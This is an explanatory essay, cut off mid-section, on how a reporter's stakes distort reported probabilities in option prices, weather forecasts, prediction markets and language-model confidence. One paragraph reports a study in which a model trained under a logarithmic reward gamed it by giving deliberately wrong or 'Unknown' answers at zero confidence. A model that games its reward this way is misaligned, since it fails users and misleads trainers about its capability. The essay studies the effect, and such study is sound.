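# When reported probabilities reflect the reporter's risk exposure rather than its beliefs

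## How a reporter's stakes enter a reported probability

A reported probability is a public statement of how likely an event is, such as a market price, a forecaster's percentage, a doctor's estimate of risk or the confidence figure in a language model's answer. Readers usually take the number for the reporter's belief, but the two can differ when the reporter's gains or losses depend on whether the event happens. Work on this problem comes from decision theory, finance, weather forecasting and, more recently, research on language model training.

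Option prices are a well-measured example from finance. An option is a contract whose value depends on the future price of a share. From the prices of a set of options, an analyst can calculate the risk-neutral probability of a crash, which is the probability those prices would imply if traders did not care about risk. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, calculated it for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1996 to 2022. On average, the prices implied a 23.6% chance that a company's shares would lose more than 20% within twelve months, but such falls happened 15.2% of the time.

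Rain forecasts can also overstate the chance of rain. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, for 42 places over 14 months. Its same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained in 5.5% of those cases.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. One of their reward schemes included a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the confidence stated for a wrong answer approaches 100%. After training under this scheme, the model got 2% of the hard questions in one test set right, compared with 21% after training with a reward for correct answers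 alone.

### Frequency, belief and report

Each of these cases involves three quantities. The frequency is how often events of that kind happen. The belief, or credence, is the probability that the reporter privately assigns to the event, before considering what it gains or loses by stating that probability. The report is the number that reaches the public.

When a reported probability differs from the historical frequency, the reporter may hold a mistaken belief rather than be shading the report. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024), in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, found that respondents to a long-running survey of investors put the probability of a catastrophic stock market crash much higher than its historical frequency. Some of the excess in option prices could likewise be sincere pessimism, but we can't find out how much by subtracting the survey's figures from Martin and Shi's,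 because the survey concerns the whole market and their figures concern single companies.

A reported probability can also differ from belief for reasons unrelated to stakes. One candidate for a language model's belief is the probability it computes internally for its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attitude cues in the prompt raised the confidence that three open models stated, and that prompt tone overall weakened the link between stated confidence and internal probabilities. Instructing the models to make the two agree had no significant effect. The experiment did not reward or penalize the models, so stakes set by the experimenters cannot explain the shift.

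Forecasts are calibrated when the reported probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, since a forecaster can be calibrated by reporting the long-run average every day, without distinguishing likely rainy days from likely dry ones. In Bickel and Kim's same-day data, rain fell in 18% of cases, and a constant forecast of 18% would have had a mean squared error of 0.148. The Weather Channel's forecasts had a lower error, 0.095, despite their bias.

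### Why the truth is the best report under the Brier score

That mean squared error is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents such rules as a game against Nature. The player quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if quoting their actual belief minimizes the player's expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other quote has a higher expected penalty.

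Let *p* be the belief and *r* the report. The Brier penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not, so the reporter expects to pay

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the truthful report is the unique best one.

The same algebra shows that the incentive to report accurately is weak close to the truth. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a forecast 0.1 away from the true probability adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, while the unavoidable part of the penalty reaches 0.25 for an even chance. A small stake elsewhere can easily be worth more than the added 0.01.

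A proper rule can penalize confident errors harshly. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) lists the logarithmic and Brier scores as the most popular strictly proper rules, and the logarithmic score's penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. Reporting one's true belief still gives the best expected score under it, because the reward for justified confidence rises along with the penalty. A harsh penalty alone is therefore not evidence that a reporter has reason to hedge.

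### What unequal weights do to the best report

The proof above assumes that the reporter cares only about the score, and equally so whether or not the event happens. Exposure is the difference between what the reporter gains or loses in the two outcomes, and some exposures leave the proof's conclusion intact. For example, if a forecaster will lose a fixed sum *K* in a flood, her expected loss rises by *pK* whatever she reports, so her best report does not change. Her best report changes when the stake makes an error, or an additional dollar, matter more in one outcome than in the other.

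To see by how much, let the squared error count *w*₁ times if the event happens and *w*₀ times if it does not. The expected penalty becomes

*w*₁*p*(1 − *r*)² + *w*₀(1 − *p*)*r*².

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the unweighted case by setting the derivative with respect to the report to zero. The same step here gives *w*₁*p*(1 − *r*) = *w*₀(1 − *p*)*r*, and hence

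*r* = *w*₁*p* / (*w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*)).

In odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, the result is simpler:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = (*w*₁ / *w*₀) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The reporter's best move is to multiply the odds it believes in by the weight ratio, *w*₁/*w*₀.

For example, a reporter might believe an event has a probability of 0.70 but be penalized four times as heavily for errors if the event doesn't happen. The odds of the belief are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by the weight ratio of one quarter lowers the odds to 0.58, which gives a report of about 0.37. The reporter thinks the event will probably happen but reports a probability below one half. The incentive to do so is considerable, because an honest report of 0.70 has an expected weighted penalty of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for a report of 0.37.

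This effect does not depend on squaring the error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a general result from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan. When a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the belief multiplied by that weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A reporter scored this way therefore gives the same forecast as an honest reporter with a different belief.

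If one outcome has zero weight, the reporter does best by reporting certainty of the other. Lerch and colleagues simulated a version of this, in which critics examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened. One forecaster used all the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of that forecaster's forecasts. Over all cases, the informed forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

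Unequal costs are often legitimate, but they cause trouble when they enter the reported probability instead of the decision based on it. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the threshold for acting is a probability of θ when a false alarm costs θ/(1 − θ) times as much as a missed event. If false alarms are four times as costly, the threshold is 0.8. The weighted report above crosses 0.5 exactly when the belief crosses 0.8, so a reader who shares the reporter's costs and acts on anything over 0.5 will act correctly. A reader who applies the costs again counts them twice, and one with different costs cannot undo the adjustment without knowing the weight ratio.

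### Why one report cannot reveal the belief

The report is the only known quantity in the formula, since the belief and the weight ratio are both unknown. If the weight ratio can take any value, a given report is consistent with every belief strictly between 0 and 1.

| Belief | Weight ratio | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.54 | 1/2 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 1/4 | 0.37 |

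Decision theorists call this the identification problem, and it arises well beyond scoring rules. In the standard theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes of belief times utility. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes the problem for an event that either happens or does not. If we replace the person's belief in each outcome with another belief, and multiply the utility in that outcome by the old belief divided by the new one, every product stays the same, and so does every choice the person would make between bets. Even a complete record of those choices would fit both sets of beliefs and utilities. Proper scoring rules have the same problem, because choosing a report is itself a choice from a menu of bets.

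*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) extends the argument to any finite number of outcomes and gives an example. A man is paralyzed by an illness but may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and refusing an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she puts the probability of recovery at 0.90. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a probability of about 0.82.

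Economists have mostly dealt with this by assuming that the value of money does not depend on the event. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability rests on that assumption. In a letter to Robert Aumann, Savage conceded that the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The assumption is reasonable for a bet on a stranger's coin toss. It is weakest for events with consequences for the reporter, which tend to be the events where people most want to know what the reporter believes.

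Separating a reporter's beliefs from their stakes requires information beyond the report. Tsakas's later method adds questions about a second, related event in which the person has no separate stake. His earlier method adds a single choice and recovers only the direction of the misreport. A record of outcomes can also help, but only with an assumption about the reporter's beliefs. If they are calibrated, a constant ratio between the reported odds and the odds implied by observed frequencies measures the weight ratio. The assumption is needed because beliefs that are too high by a constant factor in odds would produce the same record.

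### Where the formula applies

Risk premiums fit this account because a dollar that arrives in a crash is usually worth more to an investor than one that arrives in good times, and that difference acts as the weight. If we treat Martin and Shi's frequencies as traders' beliefs, the weight ratio is about 1.7 for a fall of more than 20% within a year and about 2 for a fall of more than 30%, which has an implied probability of 16.7% and a frequency of 9.3%. A higher ratio for deeper falls makes sense, since they should come in worse times. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages over many companies and months, and the true ratios would be smaller if traders were as gloomy as Goetzmann and colleagues' respondents.

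One-sided blame can also be expressed as a weight ratio. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, though the scientists were later acquitted. A false alarm would have been very unlikely to put them on trial, so a forecaster who learns from the case has a weight ratio above one and a reason to overstate the risk.

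Some training rewards have the same structure. Tan and colleagues describe a reward scheme with two functions of the stated confidence *c*, *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is the best report at every level of belief only if *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) equals *g*′(*c*)/*c*. With a squared penalty weighted *w*₁ for right answers and *w*₀ for wrong ones, these expressions equal −2*w*₁ and −2*w*₀, so the condition fails whenever the weights differ. A trainer can also introduce a weight unintentionally through the way an algorithm rescales rewards.

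The method in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) is a looser fit. It multiplies the correction for a wrong answer by a factor that grows with how confident training has made the model in that answer. The factor is not a constant ratio, and it affects which answers the model produces rather than any probability it states.

A constant weight ratio cannot explain the rain forecasts. Turning a belief of 5.5% into a report of 20% takes a ratio of about 4.3, which would also turn a belief of 19% into a report of 50%. But Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. They suspect the software caused the discrepancy at low probabilities. Forecasters set percentages indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the underlying numbers to match. It apparently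 treated everything below 30% as much the same dry forecast. A wish to avoid complaints about unexpected rain may also have contributed.

Delayed payment falls outside the formula for another reason. The formula leaves a belief of 0 or 1 unchanged, whatever the weights. Yet a contract that pays $1 in two years may sell for less than $1 today even if every trader is certain of the payment, because the buyer's money is tied up in the meantime. Limited budgets also break the formula, because a trader who thinks a contract is too cheap may lack the money to push its price up to her belief. The price then depends on how much money backs each belief, so the formula has no single belief to weight.

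A reporter can avoid a penalty for error by abstaining. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered language models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 when λ is 4. If a rational model declines at that penalty, we can infer only that it puts its chance of being right below 0.8. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed the models' stated confidence, and they almost never abstained, even when abstaining was clearly the better choice. This counts against the idea that models hedge in response to a penalty described in a prompt, but it doesn't show what a penalty applied during training would do.

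Tan and colleagues' logarithmic scheme, applied during training, made the model's answers less accurate. The scheme gives a reward of 1 + ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the reported confidence. This satisfies their condition, so honest confidence is still the best report for any given answer. But the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero gets a reward near zero, while a sincere attempt has a negative expected reward unless its chance of success exceeds about 65%. Accuracy accordingly fell proportionally most on the hard questions, but it also dropped from 63% to 20% on the easy ones. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.

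## Risk-neutral and real-world probability in market prices

A dollar is worth more to investors in a crash, so the price of crash insurance implies a higher probability of a crash than investors believe, even if nobody in the market is mistaken or dishonest. If we know how much more the dollar is worth in a crash, we can use finance theory to calculate the overstatement.

### The price of a dollar in a crash

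The simplest asset to start from pays $1 in one state of the world and nothing in any other. As Chen and Kay (2026) recount in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced such assets, and their prices became known as state prices. Any other asset is equivalent to a bundle of these assets, so a full set of state prices determines its price.

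Suppose an investor has wealth *W*ₛ in state *s* and assigns that state probability *p*ₛ. Her marginal utility, *u*′(*W*ₛ), is the value to her of one more dollar in that state. Let πₛ be the price of the claim on state *s* and *R* the riskless return, so a dollar lent today pays *R* dollars in every state.

If she buys one more claim with money she would otherwise have lent, she gives up πₛ*R* dollars in every state. This costs her πₛ*R* × E[*u*′(*W*)] in expected utility, where E[*u*′(*W*)] is her average marginal utility across states. In return she gains a dollar in state *s*, which is worth *p*ₛ*u*′(*W*ₛ) to her in advance. If the gain were larger than the cost she would buy more claims, and if it were smaller she would sell some. At her best portfolio the two are equal, which gives the first-order condition

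πₛ*R* = *p*ₛ*u*′(*W*ₛ) / E[*u*′(*W*)].

The left-hand side is the risk-neutral probability of the state, *q*ₛ. Risk-neutral probabilities are positive and sum to one, but each is the investor's probability multiplied by her relative need for money in that state. They match her beliefs only if a dollar is worth the same to her in every state. Economists call the state price divided by the probability, πₛ/*p*ₛ, the pricing kernel.

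With two states, this is the weighted-report formula with marginal utilities as the weights. Take a crash that has a real-world probability of 5% and cuts the investor's wealth from 1 to 0.8. A common assumption is that marginal utility equals *W*⁻ᵞ, where γ is called relative risk aversion. If γ is 2, a dollar after the crash is worth 1/0.64, or 1.5625 times as much as a dollar without one, and

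*q* = (0.05 × 1.5625) / (0.05 × 1.5625 + 0.95) = 0.076.

Ignoring interest, the claim costs 7.6 cents, although the buyer and the seller both put the chance at 5%. The seller expects to make 2.6 cents, as payment for taking a loss at the worst time. The result is sensitive to γ and to the depth of the crash:

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Price if wealth falls 20% | Price if wealth falls 40% |
|---|---|---|
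| 0 | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 8.1 cents |
| 2 | 7.6 cents | 12.8 cents |
| 5 | 13.8 cents | 40.4 cents |
| 10 | 32.9 cents | 89.7 cents |

Economists disagree about which row applies. Ross (2015) notes in *The Recovery Theorem* that estimates of risk aversion for the whole economy range from 2 or 3 to 500, depending on the model and the data.

The Federal Reserve (2014) found that option prices implied an average probability of about 10% for a 7% fall in the stock market, almost twice the frequency of such falls. It attributed the gap to both risk aversion and a tendency to overestimate the chances of rare events. Comparing prices with frequencies cannot separate these two causes.

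### Reading a distribution off option prices

Exchanges don't list a claim on every state of the world, but Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to build such claims from ordinary options. A put option on an index gives its owner the right to sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike, so it pays the amount by which the index finishes below the strike.

Suppose a share index stands at 100. A put with a strike of 81 costs $0.752, and one with a strike of 79 costs $0.600. A trader buys half of the first and sells half of the second. If the index finishes above 81, neither put pays anything. If it finishes below 79, the first put pays $2 more than the second, so the trader receives $1. The combination is very nearly a claim that pays $1 if the index falls by more than 20%. It costs (0.752 − 0.600)/2 = $0.076, so the risk-neutral probability of that fall is about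 7.6%, ignoring interest.

Between 79 and 81 the combination pays only part of the dollar, and moving the strikes closer together shrinks this region. In the limit,

*P*\*(index finishes at or below *K*) = *R* × (rate at which the put price rises with the strike *K*),

where the asterisk marks a risk-neutral probability. The rate at which this probability itself rises with *K* is the risk-neutral density, which describes the whole distribution. Since only some strikes trade, analysts usually fit a smooth curve through the prices and differentiate it twice.

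When an event exchange lists several thresholds for one number, subtracting prices is enough to calculate risk-neutral probabilities. Kalshi, for example, sells contracts that pay $1 if monthly consumer price inflation exceeds 0.3%, and others that pay $1 if it exceeds 0.4%. The difference between their prices is the risk-neutral probability that inflation lands between the two thresholds. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) used this method to construct 522 distributions for American inflation releases. The means of the headline inflation distributions had a typical error of 0.169 percentage points, compared with 0.331 for repeating the previous month's figure.

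Angelini also found that when inflation came in 0.1 points above economists' forecasts, the market probability that the next month's figure would exceed 0.3% rose by about 4.7 percentage points. This held after allowing for economists' new forecasts. Angelini treats the increase as a change in beliefs. This is probably right, because the alternative is that traders came to value a dollar more in a high-inflation month, and a single monthly figure changes most people's wealth very little. The same interpretation would be much less safe for a crash, which affects wealth far more.

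### Assuming how investors value money

The most direct way to recover real-world probabilities is to assume a utility function, divide each risk-neutral probability by the marginal utility of wealth in that state, and rescale the results to sum to one. With γ = 2, dividing by marginal utility means multiplying by the square of wealth. In the crash example, this gives 0.076 × 0.64 = 0.049 for the crash and 0.924 for no crash, and rescaling gives the original 5% real-world probability of a crash.

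Martin and Shi apply this to an investor who holds the whole S&P 500, so that her wealth rises and falls with the index. For a crash in a single company, they show that

*P*(crash) = *P*\*(crash) + cov\*(*R*ₘᵞ, crash) / E\*(*R*ₘᵞ),

where *R*ₘ is the return on the index, "crash" equals 1 if the company's shares crash and 0 otherwise, and asterisks again mark risk-neutral quantities. Companies tend to crash when the market is down, so the covariance is normally negative and the risk-neutral probability is too high. If the company's crash is independent of the market, the two probabilities are equal.

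Options on Apple and options on the index give the two distributions separately, but they don't show how Apple and the index move together. In Martin and Shi's example, each has a risk-neutral crash probability of 5%. If a market crash means a 20% loss and γ is 2, the formula gives Apple a real-world crash probability of 3.3% if the two always crash together and 5.1% if they never do. Martin and Shi therefore calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any relationship between the two would allow. They expect the true probability to be near the lower bound, since most shares rise and fall with the market.

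The lower bound predicted actual crashes well. They regressed crashes on the bound for falls of 10%, 20% and 30% over four horizons, and in all 12 cases the slope was close to one and the intercept was not significantly different from zero. A cruder correction, which rescaled each company's risk-neutral probability according to its past relationship with actual crashes, forecast worse at every horizon. The premium grows when the market is riskier or investors are more fearful, so a fixed ratio, such as the 1.7 calculated earlier from averages, will correct too little in a crisis and too much in calm periods.

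### Ross's recovery theorem and its critics

Ross proposed a method that requires neither a value for γ nor a history of returns. It uses state prices from every possible starting point, including states the economy is not in today. Consider an economy that moves between a good state and a bad one, with these prices for $1 delivered next year:

| State today | $1 if next year is good | $1 if next year is bad |
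|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.9025 | $0.0742 |
| Bad | $0.1216 | $0.7600 |

Ross's main assumption restricts the pricing kernel. The price of a dollar in state *j*, seen from state *i*, must equal

δ × (*h*ⱼ/*h*ᵢ) × *f*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢⱼ is the real-world probability of moving from *i* to *j*, *h* is marginal utility in each state, and δ is a constant discount for waiting. The probabilities of leaving any state must also sum to one. If we write *z* for 1/*h*, these two conditions mean that multiplying the table of prices by the column of *z* values must return the same column multiplied by δ. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees that only one column of positive values does this, apart from its scale.

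The *z* values are 1 in the good state and 0.64 in the bad state, and δ is 0.95. For the good state, 0.9025 × 1 + 0.0742 × 0.64 = 0.95, as required. Marginal utility in the bad state is 1/0.64, or 1.5625, times that in the good state. The real-world probability of moving from good to bad is 0.0742 × 0.64/0.95 = 5%, whereas the risk-neutral probability is 7.6%.

Ross's method infers risk aversion from how interest rates differ between states. A guaranteed dollar next year costs about $0.98 in the good state but only $0.88 in the bad one, where people are short of money now and expect to be better off later. Ross proves that if the riskless rate is the same in every state, his method returns the risk-neutral probabilities unchanged.

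Prices depend only on the product of probability and pricing kernel, so many combinations of the two fit the same prices. A person's choices between bets present the same identification problem. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows that Ross's restriction selects one of these combinations, which is the right one only if the kernel has no lasting component.

Permanent losses violate that condition. If every year brings the same 5% chance of permanently losing 20% of wealth, the outlook never changes, so the interest rate is constant and Ross's method gives a crash probability of 7.6% instead of 5%. The method worked in the two-state economy because the losses there were temporary. Borovička and colleagues show that it also fails under "recursive preferences", a common assumption in finance that investors care about news of the distant future as well as their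 current consumption. In both cases, the recovered probability still includes a premium for long-term risk.

The method is also hard to apply because nobody can observe today what options would cost if the economy were in its bad state. An analyst has to infer those prices from options of different maturities, assuming that the chances of moving between states stay the same over time. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) removes that assumption but requires prices for more maturities than there are states. In *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, Jackwerth and Menner (2017) found that the distributions recovered from S&P 500 options were incompatible with later returns, even after they added economically reasonable constraints. They attribute the failure partly to numerical instability.

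### What a finite set of quotes allows

Assuming a utility function avoids these problems, but only a limited number of options trade, and each has separate buying and selling prices. In *The Physical Crash Frontier*, Zhuang (2026) measured how far such quotes narrow the real-world probability of a crash without fitting a curve through the gaps. For each of 1,115 sets of S&P 500 option quotes from 2013 to 2023, Zhuang considered every risk-neutral distribution consistent with the quotes, converted it to real-world probabilities with γ = 2, and found the lowest and highest resulting chance of a fall of at least 10%.

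| Days ahead | Lowest probability (median) | Highest probability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.71% | 2.11% |
| 30 | 1.42% | 3.29% |
| 37 | 1.97% | 4.53% |

These ranges are about 80% narrower than those Zhuang obtained from only the two puts with strikes nearest the threshold. Most of the narrowing came from adding the next six puts. Even so, an analyst who estimates a 3% chance of a fall within 37 days could typically have chosen 2% or 4.5% without contradicting any quote. Uncertainty about γ adds to this uncertainty.

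The lower figures also depend on Zhuang's assumption that the index cannot finish above five times its forward price, the price agreed now for later delivery. Without some such cap, the lowest possible crash probability is zero whenever γ is above 1. When γ is 2, for example, the conversion multiplies each probability by the square of the index level and then divides by the total. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the index rises a hundred-million-fold would add only 0.01% of the index's value to the price of a call option, which pays when the index rises. But it would add 10,000 to a total that is otherwise close to 1, reducing a crash probability of 3% to about 0.0003%.

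Nobody expects such a rise, and Zhuang's results were nearly the same for any cap between two and ten times the forward price. The cap is a reasonable assumption, but it comes from common sense about share prices rather than from the quotes.

### The case for leaving the premium in

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis argued that policymakers should usually use risk-neutral probabilities, and Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016) set out the formal argument in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*. A policymaker chooses an action whose net benefit depends on which future state occurs. To maximize household welfare, she should expand the action until its marginal net benefits across states sum to zero, with each weighted by what households would give up for a benefit in that state. If households can trade claims on every state, risk-neutral probabilities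 are proportional to those weights, so using them leads to the action that maximizes household welfare. Real-world probabilities generally lead to a different action because they leave out households' aversion to risk.

For example, suppose a bank regulation costs 6 cents today for every dollar of loss it prevents in the crash described above. A regulator using the real-world probability of 5% would value the benefit at 5 cents and reject the rule. But households would pay 7.6 cents for a dollar in a crash, so they would want the rule.

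Feldman and colleagues compare this with using interest rates to weigh costs and benefits at different dates, which economists widely accept. They also answer Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford, who warned in 1997 that changes in the inflation risk premium were likely to contaminate market measures of expected inflation. Feldman and colleagues think policymakers need the information that Bernanke and Woodford treated as contamination. In their model, the central bank sets risk-neutral expected inflation equal to its target. If households particularly fear high inflation, the bank therefore aims for average inflation somewhat below the target.

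The proof requires a complete set of traded claims and identical households. It also requires the exchange rate between money and the policy's benefits to be the same in every state. This last condition is hard to meet for benefits such as jobs or health, because we can infer from market prices what a dollar is worth in a crash, but not what a job is worth. A policymaker who starts from 7.6% and then gives crashes extra weight would count their harm twice.

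The argument also doesn't make the risk-neutral figure a forecast. The Minneapolis Fed used to publish such figures for shares, property, currencies and inflation. In the accompanying explanation, *Market-Based Probabilities*, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues consider a case in which a 20% fall in property prices has a higher market-based probability than a 20% rise. They conclude that investors currently value resources more highly in the case of a fall. Investors will pay more today for a payout after a fall than for the same payout after a rise, but this could be because a fall is more likely, because money would be worth more after one, or both. A reader who wants to know how often property prices fall still needs one of the conversions above.

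### Which event contracts carry a risk premium

The same theory applies to contracts on elections, sports results and economic statistics. For any event, the risk-neutral probability is the real-world probability multiplied by average marginal utility if the event happens and divided by its overall average. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how much richer or poorer traders are when the event happens. The table uses γ = 2 and assumed effects on wealth.

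| Event | Real-world probability | Effect on wealth | Price, ignoring interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team wins a match | 50% | None | 50.0 cents |
| A party wins an election | 50% | −2% | 51.0 cents |
| A recession begins | 30% | −10% | 34.6 cents |
| The stock market crashes | 5% | −20% | 7.6 cents |
| The stock market booms | 5% | +20% | 3.5 cents |

The risk premium is negligible for sports and most political questions, but substantial for recessions, crashes and events that usually accompany them, such as emergency interest rate cuts. D'Amico, who had written a Chicago Fed Letter on the subject, told the news service MNI not to take raw quotes from interest rate futures "at face value", because they mixed a risk premium with the underlying expectation. Her adjusted figures showed a smaller chance of rate cuts than the quotes did. We would expect this, since a contract that pays when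 rates fall tends to pay in bad times.

A premium can also come from people who buy contracts to insure against their own losses. Owners of beach houses might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a hurricane with a 10% chance strikes their town. An investor with no stake in the storm would profit on average by selling at anything over 10 cents, and competition among such investors should bring the price down to about that level. The premium remains if there are too few of these investors, or if they already hold a lot of the same risk. So hedging demand should affect prices most in small markets and for losses too large or widespread to spread among investors.

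### Polymarket and Bitcoin options

When two markets sell the same claim, any premium for the underlying risk should affect both prices equally, so a difference between the prices must have another cause. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compared three contracts on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, with Bitcoin options on the exchange Binance. Each Polymarket contract paid $1 if Bitcoin was above a set price on a set date in 2023, and each option had the same threshold and nearly the same terms.

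For the September contract, Polymarket's average price was 40.4 cents and the value implied by the options was 34.8 cents, a gap of 5.6 cents. Across all three contracts the average gap was 6.3 cents. Half of a typical September gap disappeared in about four hours. Gaps were largest when the options implied a low probability and when the contract had longer to run. Portnaya attributes this to speculative demand for unlikely outcomes and compares it to the favourite-longshot bias in betting.

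The paper's other comparisons show that the size of the gap is uncertain. Options on Deribit, another exchange, gave an average gap of 11 cents for the same three contracts. Four contracts on Ethereum, a different cryptocurrency, gave only 1.3 cents, with a confidence interval that reached zero. In one of the three Bitcoin contracts, Polymarket's price was below the option value more often than above it. Even for the September contract, the gap was within the allowance for trading costs and measurement error in 59% of the hours.

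The benchmark may also be too low. Portnaya derives each value from a single option with the Black–Scholes formula, which assumes that volatility is the same at every strike. In practice, the volatility implied by option prices varies with the strike, and Portnaya describes it as falling for Bitcoin as the strike rises. If it does, Breeden and Litzenberger's method implies that the $1 claim is worth more than Portnaya's benchmark and the gap is smaller, because call prices drop faster from one strike to the next than they would at constant volatility. Portnaya argues the opposite, that allowing for the variation would widen the gap.

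### Money locked up until settlement

A price below $1 can also reflect the wait for payment. On Polymarket, traders' money usually stays locked up until the platform formally settles the contract, even if the outcome has been obvious for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe the price of a contract as

price = belief × *D*(τ),

where τ is the time to settlement and *D*(τ) is today's value of a certain dollar paid on the platform at that time. Besides interest forgone, *D* covers the inconvenience of having money tied up and the risk that something goes wrong with the platform.

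To estimate *D*, they looked at contracts where one side had traded at 90 cents or more for at least seven days in a row, and took the highest prices at each length of time to settlement. If the outcomes of those contracts were practically certain, the shortfall from $1 was the discount. Three versions of the estimate, which differ in how strictly they define the highest prices, gave average annual returns of 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89%. Any doubt traders had about the outcome would make these figures too high.

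Gebele and Matthes then checked whether the discount explained why long-dated contracts seem underpriced. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the price understated the actual frequency by about 1.7 percentage points more for each additional hundred days to settlement. Correcting for the discount reduced this increase by 48% to 88%. The share explained by the discount may be smaller, because they excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply. This removes cases in which a high price turned out to be wrong, and the price of a long-dated contract has more time to reverse.

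Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, the "No" side traded at about $0.96, which seems to imply a 4% chance that he would. Suppose ten months remained until settlement. Dividing $0.96 by the discount factor gives the corrected probabilities:

| Annual return traders require | Value of a certain $1 in ten months | Corrected probability of "No" | Corrected probability of "Yes" |
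|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | $0.975 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 4.36% | $0.965 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 6.89% | $0.946 | 100% (capped) | 0% |

A required return of 5.0% a year would account for the entire 4 cents. The correction therefore rules out reading the price as a 4% belief, but it can't distinguish a belief of 1.6% from one of zero.

The formula should be applied only to the nearly certain side of a contract, and the other side should get the remainder. A trader can buy one "Yes" and one "No" together for $1, and can merge the pair back into $1 at any time, so the two prices must sum to about $1. If the wait for the payout makes "No" too cheap, "Yes" must be too expensive by the same amount. Near 50 cents, there is no obvious reason why the wait would push the price in either direction.

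Lock-up could also raise the price of an unlikely "Yes", as in Portnaya's data, but the effect is far too small to explain her results. At an interest rate of 4.36% a year, a month's wait reduces the present value of a guaranteed dollar by less than half a cent.

The discount also depends on the platform's rules. In some Polymarket events with many possible outcomes, traders can exchange a set of "No" contracts for cash plus "Yes" contracts on the remaining outcomes. If seven of eight candidates have almost no chance, a trader holding "No" on those seven can immediately convert them into $6 and a "Yes" on the favourite. The trader then has to wait for only the last dollar, so a discount of 4 cents spread over seven contracts is about 0.6 cents each. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts in such events traded closer to $1, particularly when there were more outcomes. They also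 traded closer to $1 on Kalshi, which pays interest on traders' collateral, although the two platforms differ in many other ways.

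## When traders disagree: why a price need not be the mean belief

In the previous section's crash calculations, every trader had the same belief. When traders disagree, the price can be far from their average belief, although people often read it as that average. This can happen even when traders are risk-neutral and there is therefore no risk premium. Angelini lists risk neutrality and common prior beliefs among the strong assumptions under which a contract's price equals the probability of the event.

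Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out how far a market price can be from traders' mean belief. Researchers were already calling such prices "market probabilities", but Manski objected that they had no formal model of how differing beliefs produce a price.

### A market where everyone bets everything

Suppose a $1 "Yes" contract on an event costs π, so the matching "No" contract costs 1 − π. Each trader has a fixed budget, takes the price as given and wants the highest expected payout.

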